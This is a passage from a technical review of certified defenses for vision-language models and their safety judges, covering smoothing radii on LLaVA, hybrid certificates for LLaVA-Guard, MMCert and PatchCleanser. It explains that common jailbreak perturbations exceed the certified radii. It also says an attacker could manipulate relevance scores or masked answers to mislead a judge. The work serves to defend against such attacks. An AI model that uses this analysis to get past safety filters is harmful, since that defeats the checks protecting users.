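When $q$ is above one half, this correction only raises the estimate, so Seferis and colleagues conclude that the uncorrected value is safe to use even if $\epsilon$ is unknown. That conclusion assumes the judge mislabels harmful and harmless replies at the same rate. If only 40% of replies were harmless, and the judge accepted all of those and 40% of the harmful ones, it would label 64% of replies as harmless, and the system would certify the wrong majority.

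The researchers tested LLaVA 1.6 on harmful prompts, with $\sigma = 0.5$. The radius they obtained with 100 noisy copies was about half the radius with 10,000. Using 100 copies took 2.8 seconds on four A100 processors, while using 1,000 took about 38 seconds.

The radius is small compared with the changes made by the attacks described earlier. With colour values on the usual scale from 0 to 1, the radius would be about 1.6 even if all 10,000 copies received the same verdict. Turning a single black pixel white is a change of 1.73, so the guarantee doesn't cover even a one-pixel patch. Spread evenly over an image of 336 by 336 pixels, a change of 1.6 moves each colour value by less than one step out of 255. Common jailbreak attacks allow each value to change by 16 steps or more.

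*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) extended the guarantee to attacks that change both the image and the text. It certified the verdicts of LLaVA-Guard, a model that labels inputs as safe or unsafe, on examples where the text and image are harmful only in combination. Separate certificates for text and image don't guarantee the verdict when both change, because an attack can stay within both limits and still change the verdict.

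On the 100 examples where at least one method certified something, the average image radius was 3.76 when the attacker could also append one token to the prompt. That radius covers about four pixels turning from black to white. Computing the full certificate took about 500 seconds per example on an H100 processor.

The result also depends on a very cautious filter. It labels an input unsafe if the estimated probability of an "unsafe" verdict exceeds 0.0046%, so a handful of such verdicts among 10,000 copies is enough. This threshold makes unsafe content harder to hide, but it could also block many harmless inputs.

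Delattre and colleagues also tried a method modelled on MMCert, which keeps random parts of the image and text. Its threat model limits how many parts the attacker can change, not how much each one changes, so it is closer to a patch attack. The method certified none of their examples, probably because it often discarded parts that the harmful meaning depended on.

In principle, PatchCleanser's proof could apply to a vision-language model that answers a fixed question with "yes" or "no" and always gives the same answer to the same input. Free text makes agreement harder to define. A judge might decide that "closed until nine" means the same as both "closed" and "opens at nine", but that those two differ from each other. Whether a row of masked answers agrees would then depend on which answers the judge compared. The attacker can also influence some of those answers and might use them to mislead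 the judge.

### Adding a relevance score without losing the guarantee

PatchCleanser's proof suggests that using a relevance score to decide which masks to skip would be unsafe, though this is an inference rather than an experimental result. In the nine-cell example, if an attacker manipulated the score so that mask B was skipped, the other three masks would all give "open" and PatchCleanser would return the wrong answer. Skipping a mask would be safe only with a separate proof, such as one showing that the score gap is too large for any permitted attack to close.

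PatchCleanser could use the relevance score to choose the order in which it examines dissenting masks. Testing the most promising mask first could save time. If the image meets the certification condition, no dissenting mask with a wrong label can pass in any order, so an attacker who manipulated the score could slow the defense to its worst-case running time but could not change its answer.

A system could also use relevance to add masks to the fixed set, for example to hide a suspicious object more precisely. Certification would then have to check every extra mask that an attacker could make the scorer choose, in combination with all the other masks. More combinations would have to give the correct label, so certified accuracy could fall.

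Relevance can also be used safely in training, because the proof doesn't depend on how the classifier was trained. Saxena and colleagues used a simple form of relevance when they trained more often with masks over the centre of the sign, where the symbol usually is. Their deployed defense still used all 36 masks, and they ran the certification check on the newly trained classifier. A learned relevance score could guide the choice of training masks in the same way.
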